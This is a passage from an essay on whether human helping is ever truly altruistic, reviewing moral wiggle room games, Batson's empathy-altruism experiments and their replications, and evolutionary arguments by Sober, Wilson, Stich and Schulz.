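Suppose a player would choose the equal split rather than leave the stranger with $1. If she looks and finds that the $6 option leaves him with $1, she can choose the equal split. If she finds that it gives him $5, she can take the $6 with a clear conscience. Looking can't lead to a result she likes less, and half the time it leads to one she likes more. So if she cares only about what each of them gets, she should look. But 14 of the 32 players in this version never pressed the button to look.

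Dana and colleagues also had pairs of players decide together. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes the game with players called Alice and Bob. Each chooses either $6 apiece for the two of them and $1 for a third person, Cindy, or $5 for all three. The selfish option takes effect only if both choose it, so Alice's choice matters only if Bob has been selfish, and then she alone decides whether Cindy gets $1 or $5. This is almost the same decision as in the plain game, except that Bob's extra dollar is also at stake. Yet players were much more likely to be selfish in pairs, where neither could take all the blame.

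Dana and colleagues conclude that many people who choose fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the hidden-payoff game without letting the experimenters know who had chosen what, and got the same result. So the players can't just have been trying to impress the experimenters. They more likely wanted to think well of themselves, since a player who doesn't look at the stranger's payoff can take $6 and tell herself that the stranger may have done well too.

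Overcoming Bias' *More Moral Wiggle Room* describes a follow-up in which 40 of 63 people seemed to weigh another person's payoff heavily when they could see it. When people had to ask to see it, they tended not to.

This is good evidence that a fair choice in the plain game doesn't show concern for the stranger. It isn't evidence that nobody has such concern, since more than half the players pressed the button to see how their choice would affect the stranger. Some who didn't press it may also have cared a little, and would have given up a dollar if they had seen the stranger's loss. Others may have pressed it because they would have felt bad about not looking, which is also a concern about themselves.

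### What rewards and publicity hide

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole also included self-image in a theory they published in 2006. They suppose that people differ in how much they care about others, how much they like money and how much they want to look good. All three can lead someone to do a good deed, and observers see only the deed. The doer may also have to infer the motive from the deed, because people forget why they did things and judge their own character partly by their past behaviour.

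When nobody pays blood donors or knows who they are, observers can reasonably credit unusually generous donors with unusual concern for others. If the clinic starts to pay, some people will come for the money. In a simplified version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the share of a donor's extra generosity that observers should attribute to concern is

*V*c / (*V*c + *y*²*V*m)

where *V*c is how much concern varies between people, *V*m is how much their liking for money varies, and *y* is the size of the payment. Suppose the two vary equally. With no payment, the share is 1, so observers can attribute all of it to concern. With a payment of one unit it falls to 1/2, and with two units to 1/5. The donor may care about patients exactly as much as before, but her deed is weaker evidence of it.

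Publicity also makes a donor's motive harder to judge. A donor whose name goes on a hospital plaque may want to help the hospital or to be recognized, and the more people will see the plaque, the harder it is to rule out the second motive. Anonymous gifts are better evidence of concern for others, but observers can't use them to judge the donors, because they don't know who gave.

If people give partly to be seen as kind, or to see themselves that way, a payment can reduce giving. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, 52% of women agreed to take a health test to become blood donors without payment. With an offer of about $7, 30% agreed, and when they could pass the money to a children's charity, 53% did. The payment had no clear effect on men. Field studies of actual blood donation have mostly found that rewards increase it. But the women's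 answers are hard to explain if they cared only about patients and money, since the payment would then have been an extra reason to say yes.

### Looking for motives in the brain

Since the same behaviour can have different motives, and people can be wrong about their own, some researchers have looked at brain activity. In 2007 the economist William Harbaugh, with Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart, published a study of 19 women who each received $100. A scanner recorded their brain activity while some of the money went to a local food bank. The women could accept or refuse some transfers, but others were compulsory, like a tax.

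Parts of the brain that respond to rewards, including the ventral striatum, became more active even when the transfer to the food bank was compulsory. Because the women hadn't chosen to give, this looks like satisfaction that the food bank was better off. The activity was greater when the transfer was voluntary, as one would expect if there is also a warm glow. Women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains, relative to their own, gave nearly twice as often.

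These results fit Andreoni's model well, but they don't show what the women ultimately wanted. Butler would say that a woman who already wants hungry people to eat will be pleased when the food bank gets money. A hedonist would say she wants hungry people to eat only for the sake of that pleasure. Both would expect the same activity in the scanner. Brain areas that respond to rewards also respond to many other things, so the activity may not even indicate pleasure.

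Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues tried in 2016 to distinguish two motives behind the same generous choice. To induce empathy, they had some participants watch a partner receive painful shocks. Other participants had a partner who gave up money to spare them shocks, which gave them a reason to return the favour. Both groups then decided whether to give up money for their partners. The researchers couldn't identify the motive from the level of activity in the relevant brain areas, but they could predict it much better than chance from how those areas influenced one another.

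Brain scans can sort people into groups, but researchers must first establish by other means what motivates each group. Hein and colleagues assumed that people who had watched someone suffer were acting from empathy, and trained their prediction on those cases. If some of them gave only to relieve their own distress, the method would have classed that as empathy too. Wanting to repay a favour could also be a sense of duty, gratitude that includes real concern for the other person, or a mixture.

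### People who give a kidney to a stranger

A person who gives a kidney to a stranger undergoes surgery, accepts some medical risk and is left with a scar, usually without ever meeting the recipient. Money can't be the reason where the law forbids payment, and the donor can't expect the favour to be returned. If the size of a sacrifice could reveal a motive, we would expect it to do so in this case.

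Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people in a 2014 study. The donors were better at recognising fear in photographs of faces, and their right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to those faces. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues asked donors and others to choose between money for themselves and money they would share with somebody else. Most people become much less generous as the other person goes from a close friend to a near-stranger, but the donors' generosity declined far less.

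Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), gave questionnaires about moral values to 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar people who had not. The donors extended moral concern to a wider range of people and other beings, and agreed more strongly that one ought to help wherever help does the most good, regardless of who benefits. They did not score higher on the importance of caring for others and avoiding harm, perhaps because nearly everyone thinks these matter. They scored higher on one measure of loyalty to groups, although the researchers had expected them to score lower.

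Together, the studies make some explanations less likely. We would not expect people who wanted only admiration to be unusually quick to notice fear in a stranger's face. But sensitivity to fear might make a person want to help someone who is afraid, or want to stop feeling upset by that fear. The questionnaires are also ambiguous, because a person who strongly believes that she ought to help strangers may give out of duty. Law and colleagues questioned people after they had donated, so some may have come to hold these values by thinking about what they had done. Donating could also have made them more generous in the laboratory, because someone who sees herself as the kind of person who gives a kidney to a stranger has a reason to keep acting like one.

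A change in the situation might again separate some of these motives. Suppose that a week before the operation, the hospital tells a donor that the patient has received a kidney from someone else. If she wanted the patient to get well, she should be glad. If she wanted to be the one who saved a life, she will be disappointed, although she may be glad as well. In reality she could still give her kidney to somebody else on the waiting list, and she would have good reason to do so whether she cared about strangers in general or still wanted to save a life herself.

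## Experiments on why people help those they feel for

C. Daniel Batson has spent decades setting up laboratory situations that resemble the case of the kidney donor who hears that her patient no longer needs her donation. He believes that people who feel for someone in need often come to want that person's good for its own sake. He calls this the **empathy-altruism hypothesis**.

Batson uses "empathy" to mean empathic concern, which includes feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness towards someone in need. He contrasts it with personal distress, which means feeling alarmed, anxious or upset oneself. A driver who comes across a bad accident may feel both. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) argue that distress makes people want to feel better, while empathic concern makes them want the other person to be better off. They accept that empathic concern is usually unpleasant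 too.

There is good reason to think that feeling for someone leads people to help them. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants took a placebo capsule and then heard a fictional news report about Katie Banks, who was struggling after her parents died in an accident. The experimenters asked some participants to imagine how Katie felt and others to listen for the broadcaster's techniques. They also told some that the capsule would relax them and others that it would arouse them. People who imagined Katie's feelings and expected the capsule to relax them were the most likely to offer help. Those who imagined her feelings but expected the capsule to arouse them helped less, probably because they thought it was causing their feelings.

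People also tend to help with the particular problem they feel for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues about a young woman with two different problems. Participants who took her perspective on one problem became more willing to help her with that problem but not the other. If they had only wanted to cheer themselves up by being kind, helping with either problem would have worked.

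### Selfish reasons to help someone you feel for

An egoist can accept that empathy makes people help and still say they do it for themselves. Batson and Shaw quote the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville, who thought nobody deserves credit for saving a baby about to fall into the fire. He argued that watching it fall would have caused us pain, so by saving it "we only obliged our selves". Other egoists say that people who feel for someone expect more blame or guilt if they do nothing, or may expect more praise and pride if they help.

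Each of these desires could be satisfied in a different way:

| What the helper ultimately wants | What else would satisfy her |
|---|---|
| To stop feeling distressed | Getting away from the person in need, or seeing someone else help |
| To avoid blame or guilt | Secrecy, a good excuse, or someone else's help |
| To earn praise or feel proud | Nothing, though a failed attempt to help might be enough |
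| To share the person's joy at being better off | Seeing the person's troubles end for any reason |
| The person's own good | Anything that ends the person's troubles, even if she never hears about it |

Batson's method was to offer people one of these alternatives and see whether those who felt empathy would still help.

### Taking Elaine's shocks

Batson and four colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched another student called Elaine over what she believed was closed-circuit television. It was really a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. Elaine attempted a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she clearly found very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she told the assistant, Martha, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. Martha suggested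 that the participant might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would.

The experimenters varied how easily participants could get away. They told some that if they said no, they would have to watch Elaine go through eight more trials, and told others that they could leave.

Earlier research had found that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the experimenters varied empathy by giving participants a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some participants read answers very like their own, and others read very different ones.

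If people who feel for Elaine help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave. If they want her to stop suffering, being free to leave shouldn't matter, because she will keep getting shocks after they leave. Both sides expected participants who felt little empathy to leave if they could.

| Participant | If empathic people want relief from distress | If they want Elaine's good | Result |
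|---|---|---|---|
| Like Elaine, must keep watching | More help | More help | More help |
| Like Elaine, free to leave | Less help | More help | More help |
| Unlike Elaine, must keep watching | More help | More help | More help |
| Unlike Elaine, free to leave | Less help | Less help | Less help |

The results matched Batson's prediction. If, as an egoist might say, Elaine's pain was especially upsetting to people who resembled her, they should have been especially eager to leave.

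By 1991 Batson and his colleagues had run more than half a dozen experiments of this kind, using two kinds of need and two ways of varying how easily people could escape. The same pattern appeared whenever helping was only moderately demanding. In one study, though, they told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even people who felt a lot of empathy tended not to help if they could leave. Batson's explanation is that they did want to help Elaine but wanted even more to avoid the pain. This is plausible, since a desire can be ultimate without being strong. But it lets him explain both helping and leaving, so this study is much weaker evidence for his view than the ones with milder shocks.

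### A memory one can't walk away from

Leaving the room may not end a person's distress. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris, Stich and colleagues ask whether you would expect to stop worrying about your mother if you left her in grave distress without helping. People who felt for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her, while people who felt little expected to forget her. If so, both groups did what they expected would bring them relief, and the results are what an egoist would predict.

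In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help only to relieve their own distress. They varied how easily participants expected to be able to stop thinking about the person in need. People who felt more empathy were more likely to help even when they expected this to be fairly easy, which suggests that relief was not their only motive.

### Janet's secret reader

Participants may have feared looking callous, because Martha and the experimenter both knew whether they had agreed to take Elaine's place. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation*, had proposed that other people's judgment plays a part in empathic helping. On this view, people who have shown they feel sorry for someone expect others to think badly of them if they do nothing.

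Fultz and colleagues tested this idea in 1986, in two studies with similar results. In the second, female students thought they were taking part in research on how people form impressions. Each read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The researchers told half the readers to be objective and concentrate on how Janet got her message across, and the other half to imagine how she felt. The students then got an unexpected chance to volunteer for a study of long-term relationships, in which they would meet Janet and perhaps become her friend. They said how many hours they would spend with her over the next month.

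Some participants had good reason to think that nobody would know if they refused. The notes came in a sealed envelope, and the experimenters said that no one else would ever read them. Participants answered questions about Janet anonymously and returned their decision in another sealed envelope to a professor who, as far as they knew, had no idea that Janet was lonely. Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Other participants knew that the experimenter would read the notes and see their decision, and that Janet would find out if they refused.

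Readers who imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who stayed objective, whether or not anyone would know. If empathic people help because they fear disapproval, secrecy should have removed this difference.

### Guilt, pride and joy

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else knows. In 1988, Batson and colleagues tried to remove this guilt by giving people good excuses not to help. In one study, participants could pledge time to help a young woman in need. The pledge form showed some of them that five of the seven people before them had agreed to help, and others that only two had. People with little empathy helped less when most others had refused, while people with a lot of empathy helped about as much in both cases.

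In another study, each correct answer on one task earned a participant a ticket in a raffle for $30, while each correct answer on a second task spared another student a shock. The experimenters told some participants that most people preferred working with numbers, or with letters, naming whichever one the raffle task used. This gave those participants an excuse to earn tickets, since they could tell themselves that they just liked the task better. Again, only those who felt little empathy used the excuse.

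In one of the three studies, participants could volunteer to take another student's shocks, but would take them only if they passed a qualifying task. Some believed that most students passed it, and others that most failed. Those who thought it was hard could volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame, which would suit anyone who wanted only a clear conscience. Participants who felt little empathy did worse when they thought the task was hard, while those who felt a lot did better, as one would expect if they wanted to take the shocks.

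Pride is harder to test, because only the person who helps can earn it. Batson's group led people to expect that they could spare someone electric shocks without harm to themselves, then told half of them that they wouldn't get the chance. Some of that half also learned that the person would no longer be shocked anyway. If empathic people wanted the pride of helping, they should have been disappointed to lose the chance even when the person was spared. Instead, they felt about as good as those who had helped, and they felt worse only if the person still faced the shocks.

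In 1989 Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed another selfish motive, the wish to share in the other person's happiness when things improve. Empathic people with this motive would also be content if someone else provided the help, so the study of pride can't rule it out. Smith and colleagues pointed out that such people should lose interest in helping if they didn't expect to learn the outcome. Batson's group published its own experiments on the idea in 1991 and concluded that it didn't explain their results.

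### Feeling at one with another person

The psychologist Robert Cialdini had earlier defended selfish explanations of helping. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argue that when we are close to someone, or take their perspective, we come to see some of ourselves in them. If so, the line between self and other is less clear, and helping them may not be selfless.

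In the first of three studies by Cialdini and colleagues, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They imagined that this person had just lost their apartment, and chose one of seven responses, from doing nothing to letting the person move in rent-free. They also rated how much empathic concern they felt. To measure "oneness", the researchers asked them to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best described the relationship, and to say how much they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them.

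Cialdini and colleagues found that students felt more concern for, and more oneness with, people they were closer to, and that both feelings went with greater willingness to help. But among students who felt equally at one with the person, those who felt more concern were no more willing to help. Among students who felt equal concern, those who felt more oneness were still more willing to help. The researchers concluded that concern matters mainly as a sign of oneness.

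Batson and colleagues replied the same year that the studies had methodological problems. In two experiments designed to avoid those problems, they found that empathy clearly led to helping. Cialdini's first study also has a more obvious limitation, because saying you would let your sister move in requires no sacrifice.

Even if Cialdini's statistics are right, it isn't clear what oneness has to do with selfishness. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is being prudent, because she will be the 70-year-old who spends the money. Doris, Stich and colleagues point out that helping someone else would be selfish in this way only if the helper believed that the two of them were literally one person. Choosing circles that overlap a lot, or saying "we", doesn't show that a helper believes this. May has argued that somebody who thought she existed in two bodies would be delusional. Cialdini and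 colleagues say they mean that identities merge in people's concepts, not physically. But a student who feels at one with her evicted sister still knows that it is her sister who needs somewhere to sleep.

Miyazono and Inarimori think the idea makes more sense if people merge into a group. Someone who feels for Elaine starts thinking of the two of them as "we" and wants things to go well for *us*. Miyazono and Inarimori call the resulting help altruistic at the level of individuals and egoistic at the level of the group. By May's test, the motive is at least partly altruistic, like Liz's in her game of tennis, if the helper wants the other person's benefit for its own sake, as part of what is good for both of them.

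### Repeating the experiments

Most of these experiments had few participants, and small published studies often exaggerate effects. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a much larger experiment online with 680 people, after registering their plans in advance. They confirmed that empathy and helping go together, and called their findings "unambiguously supportive" of the link.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the Janet experiment with 280 students, again with a plan registered in advance. Neither instructing students to imagine how the writer felt nor keeping their decision secret significantly changed how much time they offered, but students who reported more empathy did offer more time. They consider this a partly successful replication, which seems fair for the link between empathy and helping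 but generous for the effects of the instructions and secrecy.

Fultz's argument depended on the instructions. The experimenters chose at random who would imagine Janet's feelings, so any difference in helping had to come from the instructions. A connection between reported empathy and helping is weaker evidence, since sociable people might both feel more for a lonely student and be happier to meet her. Secrecy can help show why the instructions increase helping only if they do increase it.

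Students in the replication read one note instead of two, and in 1986 the second note explained what Janet needed. Men also took part, and read a note from "Mark". These differences might have affected the result, or the original result might have been a fluke.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for caution about the older studies. It combines 177 comparisons from 85 papers in which experimenters used instructions to raise or lower empathy. The table gives the average differences in reported empathic concern, in standard deviations.

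| Comparison | Difference in empathic concern |
|---|---|
| Imagine the person's feelings, compared with no instructions | 0.08 higher, which could easily be chance |
| Stay objective, compared with no instructions | 0.45 lower |
| Imagine the person's feelings, compared with staying objective | 0.68 higher |

Most of the older experiments compared people who imagined the feelings of the person in need with people who stayed objective, and called the two groups high and low in empathy. It now seems that the high-empathy group felt about as much as people normally do, while the instructions to stay objective made the other group feel less. If so, Fultz and colleagues learned more about what happens when people feel less than usual for Janet, a lonely student, than about what happens when they feel more. The instructions to stay objective could also have reduced helping for other reasons. For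 example, participants told to study how Janet gets her message across might assume that the experimenter isn't interested in whether they befriend her.

The size of the difference is uncertain too. Of the 107 comparisons between imagining and staying objective, 90 (84%) were statistically significant, though a typical study had only about a 70% chance of finding a significant difference. This suggests that some studies without significant results went unpublished. McAuliffe and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this and got estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. They think a medium-sized difference is most likely, partly because other comparisons also show that staying objective lowers empathy.

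This does not directly undermine the Elaine study, which varied empathy through similarity rather than instructions, and the analysis does not measure helping. But if researchers sometimes left out disappointing results about feelings, they may also have left out disappointing results about helping.

McAuliffe and colleagues also think altruistic motives probably play some part in most everyday help for people in need, since people seem to feel for others without anyone asking them to. They acknowledge that this follows only if Batson is right about what empathic concern makes people want.

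Most of this research relies on what people say they feel, which may not be reliable. The British Psychological Society reports a brain study of people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Their brains responded to a stranger's distress in a way normally seen only when someone close to us is suffering. Yet people in the comparison group, who hadn't donated, rated themselves just as empathic as the donors did.

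### God, duty and habit

Suppose that larger studies confirmed every one of Batson's results. Some other explanations would still fit.

Many people believe that a supernatural being knows what they do and think, and may punish them for it in this life or the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fultz's precautions, including the sealed envelope, would not have reassured them. The same fear could explain why people who were free to leave still took Elaine's shocks, as long as they also thought that God was more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they felt sorry for. Otherwise it wouldn't explain why empathy made a difference. Researchers could test this explanation by running the experiments with people who don't believe in any such being. If the pattern stayed the same, fear of God couldn't be the general explanation.

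Batson recognises that people might help to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness or the greatest good of the greatest number. He calls this motive **principlism**, and in 2011 he wrote that he knew of no clear evidence either that it exists or that it doesn't. It would be neither egoistic nor altruistic, as when Emma takes food to a sick neighbour only because the norms she grew up with require it.

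Some evidence counts against particular principles as people's motive for helping. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, people who had imagined a needy person's feelings were more likely to give her an unfair advantage than people who had stayed objective. Those who gave her the advantage can't have been trying only to be fair, but they might have been following a different rule, such as "help people you feel sorry for".

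McCauley and colleagues found that students who endorsed a "principle of care", that one should help people in need, tended to volunteer more, most clearly when their decisions were private. Students who thought it important to *show* others that they were moral seemed to help more when others would know. McCauley and colleagues infer that the first group were genuinely concerned for strangers and that the second wanted to avoid disapproval. The first inference is less secure, because someone who believes in the principle might volunteer in private just to live up to it.

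In a study of people who do unusual amounts for strangers, Law and colleagues (2026) found that empathy and reasoning each predicted altruism independently. The people most willing to weigh everyone's welfare equally often scored high on both. So empathy doesn't seem to be the only thing that leads people to help strangers, but we can't tell from this finding whether a donor who decides to give through reasoning ultimately cares about the recipient or about doing what she has concluded is right.

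People live by many rules besides moral principles. Doris, Stich and colleagues note that any norm a culture teaches might give people an ultimate desire to obey it, and think that defenders of altruism haven't begun to rule such desires out. Ordinary politeness could explain some of the help in these experiments, since refusing a direct request is awkward. But this explanation would still have to account for why people who felt little for Elaine were so ready to refuse.

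People may also sometimes help without any ultimate desire at all. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argued in 2015 that some helping is habitual, because it brought rewards in the past, and that some is an inherited response that served our ancestors well. Someone may hold a door open out of habit, for example, without wanting anything in particular. Habit seems less likely to explain why someone would take electric shocks in a stranger's place, which few people have done before, and even less likely to explain why someone would try harder on a test that most people fail.

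### What is left when the rivals fail

Batson argues for altruism by elimination. He says that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, accounts for all the evidence. He quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be true, and concludes that "we seem forced to accept this improbable hypothesis as true", at least until someone finds new evidence or a better egoistic explanation.

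Batson argues by elimination, so his argument is only as good as his list of other possible motives. That list has left out fear of God, and ruling out selfish motives can't show that people are altruistic while duty, social norms and habit remain possible explanations. The argument works better against egoism, because egoism is also false if somebody helps only out of duty.

Cialdini and colleagues object that Batson ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different experiments, so a different selfish motive may have been at work each time. A participant who can keep her decision secret might still act from guilt, and one who has a good excuse might still want to feel less sad. This is a fair objection to any single experiment, but it is an unlikely explanation of all of them together. Whenever experimenters removed one selfish reason for helping, another would have had to be strong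 enough to keep empathic people helping, while people who felt little empathy mostly avoided helping when they easily could. It is simpler to suppose that the empathic people wanted the same thing throughout.

Egoists also have more to prove. Miyazono and Inarimori note that a single altruistic motive would refute egoism, even if it were mixed with a selfish one.

So the experiments give us a reason to doubt that people who help those they feel for do it only to relieve their own distress, avoid blame or win praise. They are weaker evidence that these people want the other person's good for its own sake, because they don't rule out that people help from a sense of duty. The Janet instructions also didn't affect helping in 2024, which weakens the evidence further.

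### Whether anyone could verify altruism

In *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, Piaia Mendonca (2023) argues that if altruism is defined as requiring an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare, it is virtually impossible to verify whether it exists, and the concept is of little use to science. He proposes treating altruism as a virtue instead, which he believes is closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word.

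No experiment can exclude every hidden motive, but experiments can still provide evidence about motives. If people who felt for Elaine had left as soon as they could, that would have been evidence against Batson's hypothesis. People who expected to forget Elaine, or who had an excellent excuse, could also have behaved as egoists predicted, but mostly they didn't. Teachers reason in the same way when they infer what a student ultimately wants from whether the student stays interested in a subject after the grades are in. Such inferences can be wrong, but they are based on evidence.

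Redefining altruism would leave open the question of why people help. We could call Lincoln virtuous for pulling the pigs out of the mud and still want to know whether he would have driven on if he could have had peace of mind without rescuing them.

Piaia Mendonca also worries that believing in egoism makes people more selfish. Someone who thinks that every kind impulse is selfish underneath may come to see volunteering as hypocrisy and stop doing it. This would be a bad effect of the belief, but it wouldn't be evidence against it. Still, if Piaia Mendonca is right that nobody can settle the question, people who believe in egoism have no good reason to think so badly of their own impulses.

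## What evolution can show about motives

Batson's experiments were designed to infer people's motives from how their behavior changes with their circumstances. Some philosophers and biologists have instead studied how people came to have motives. If natural selection shaped what human beings want, we might learn which desires we have by finding out which ones helped our ancestors leave descendants.

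Many people think evolution shows that we are selfish. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." On this view, people who help others to their own disadvantage reproduce less, so everybody alive today must descend from egoists.

Biological altruism is different from an altruistic motive, and either can exist without the other. A worker bee is biologically altruistic but presumably has no motive at all. A mother who sits up all night with her feverish daughter may want only for the girl to get well, although she is also helping to spread her own genes, which she may never have heard of. The reason selection favoured a desire can differ from what the desire is for. Children like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a child who asks for a biscuit isn't trying to get energy.

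### Two ways to make a parent care

Even so, selection might favour one kind of motive over another. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argue that it would favour parents who care directly about their children. They chose parental care because selection plainly promotes it, so they could avoid the dispute over whether biological altruism exists. Human parents help their children for many years, presumably because they want them to do well, but it is unclear whether that desire is ultimate.

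Sober and Wilson imagine three kinds of parent. An altruistic parent wants her child to do well for the child's own sake. A hedonistic parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her child does well and bad when her child does badly. A pluralistic parent has both motives. To judge which kind selection would produce, they ask whether our ancestors could have had the motive, how much energy it would take to build and run, and how reliably it would make parents help. They see no reason to think altruism does worse on the first two, so their argument depends on reliability.

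Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out the steps in more detail. Suppose a toddler falls into a pond. In an altruistic parent, the process is short:

belief that the child needs help + ultimate desire to help her → wading in

A hedonistic parent needs more steps:

belief that the child needs help → distress

distress + ultimate desire to avoid pain + belief that helping will end the distress → desire to help → wading in

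Another kind of hedonist feels nothing yet, but helps because she believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't.

Sober and Wilson argue that the hedonist's extra steps can fail. An exhausted father might see that his child needs help but feel little distress. Selection would also have had to make the feelings strong enough. If seeing their children do well were not more pleasant than chocolate ice cream or a massage, hedonistic parents would neglect their children for these things.

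If each motive alone would lead a parent to help nine times out of ten, and the two fail independently, a parent with one motive would fail to help one time in ten, and a parent with both would fail one time in a hundred.

Sober and Wilson's last argument is about learning. A hedonist who finds that looking after her baby brings her sleepless nights and little joy has a reason to stop. They say her desire to help would survive only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

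### Stich's objection

Stich rejects most of this. Fear also depends on a link between a belief and a feeling, and it evolved anyway, even though selection could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Fear has to have the right strength too, since a tiger on the path must frighten us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run away. An altruistic parent would need similar tuning, because her desire for her child's good has to outweigh her other ultimate desires. Backups also take resources, and people manage with one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson don't show that a second route to parental care would be worth the resources it takes.

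These replies show that a parent who depends on her feelings could be reliable, but not that she is a hedonist. Fear may make people want to get away from the tiger, not just to stop feeling afraid. Distress at a child's fall could likewise make a parent want the child to be safe.

Stich takes the argument about learning more seriously. Both kinds of hedonist need a belief that connects helping with feeling better, and experience or a bad theory could destroy it. A mother whose baby keeps crying whatever she does might conclude only that she hasn't found the right way to help, which would leave the belief intact. But she might conclude that helping never makes her feel better and that going for a walk does. A hedonist who believed this would look after her baby only by accident. An altruistic mother doesn't need any belief about her own feelings to look after her baby.

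Stich answers that the link might not be an ordinary belief. People speak according to grammatical rules that they can't state, and mistaken ideas about the rules don't change how they speak. Psychologists have also proposed that young children have built-in assumptions about how objects behave, which still affect them as adults after they have learned better. Stich calls such things **sub-doxastic states**, which work like beliefs in some ways but hardly respond to evidence and usually can't be noticed by introspection. If parents had a state of this kind representing that they would feel bad unless they helped, no disappointment would remove it. A hedonist would then look after her child as reliably as an altruist, but her desire to help would still be instrumental because it would depend on her desire to avoid pain.

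Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out that parents are like this. He is right, though his hedonist is unusual. If she were offered the pill that would have spared Lincoln his worry about the pigs, she would still help her child, because nothing could stop her from expecting to feel bad if she didn't. Experiments that work by changing what people expect to feel couldn't distinguish her from an altruist either.

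### The cost of working it out

Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, bases a different argument on cognitive efficiency. Someone who cares only about herself has to work out each time whether helping would serve her interests, a step that someone who simply wants to help can skip. Schulz argues that organisms therefore often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motivation.

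This partly avoids Stich's objection, because even a hedonist with an unshakeable link between helping and feeling better has to use that link when deciding whether to help. Skipping this step may save a parent at the edge of a pond very little effort, but it saves more when the person in need is outside the family. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) point out in *The Ways of Altruism* that whether to help can depend on how closely the two are related, whether the other will return the favour, and whether anyone punishes those who don't help. An egoist often can't find these things out, let alone combine them correctly. Selection would then favour rough rules, such as helping one's offspring when they are in need.

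But a rough rule can be wrong, and an egoist who calculates can adapt to unusual cases. Piccinini and Schulz accept that egoism may work best where a favour clearly obliges the other person to return it. So the argument from efficiency supports a mixture of motives, which is all a defender of altruism needs.

### Desires that people learn through reward

Piccinini and Schulz also think that the usual division between egoism and altruism is incomplete because it sorts desires only by what they are for. They propose considering how desires arise as well.

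| What the desire is for | How it arises | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Mainly from an innate disposition that evolved at least partly because it helps others to reproduce | A parent's urge to soothe a crying baby | Classical altruism |
| Another's good | Mainly from learning through reward, which evolved because it benefits the learner | A soldier's care for his comrades | Nonclassical altruism |
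| Nobody's good in particular | In any way | Joining a fight for the adventure, and so protecting the community | Impersonal agency |
| One's own good | In any way | Helping someone who will have to return the favour | Egoism |

Learning through reward is very old, and even sea slugs do it. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that such learning can strengthen desires as well as habits. A recruit might at first share his water mainly to avoid punishment, with only a slight wish to help. If his unit rewards him with acceptance and trust, then after months of training and combat he may want his comrades to be safe for their own sake.

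Selection should favour an innate desire to help where helping nearly always increases reproductive success, as with one's own children. A learned desire is better where the right policy on helping differs between generations but stays the same for most of an individual's life. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups whose members sometimes take without giving, so an animal does better if it learns whom to help than if it helps every member and loses out to freeloaders.

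According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nonclassical altruism also includes instrumental desires for someone else's good. Piccinini and Schulz's own definition is more sensible because it requires an ultimate desire. Without that requirement, the businessman who wanted patients to recover so that the town would admire him would be an altruist of a sort.

### Whether the origin of a desire matters

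On this scheme, the soldier's altruism has what the encyclopedia calls a taint of egoism, because he wants his comrades to do well only because wanting it has benefited him. A comparison makes it easier to judge whether this makes him less of an altruist. Imagine two army medics who run out under fire to reach a wounded man. They differ only in how they came to care about their comrades. One has been tender-hearted since infancy, and the other learned to care through years of praise. Neither now expects anything in return, and both would be just as glad if somebody else had already brought the man in.

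Stich argues that a desire that began as a means to something else can become ultimate. He describes Tom, who ran every day as a teenager because he hoped to make the US Olympic team. Tom later realised that he would never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day and doesn't think it will get him anything else. His desire, like Emma's wish to obey the norms she grew up with, began as instrumental and has become ultimate. According to Stich, both egoists and their opponents would call a desire for another person's good ultimate if the person doesn't now believe that satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. Someone could still insist that a desire that began as a means always remains one, but Stich replies that this isn't what the two sides have been arguing about.

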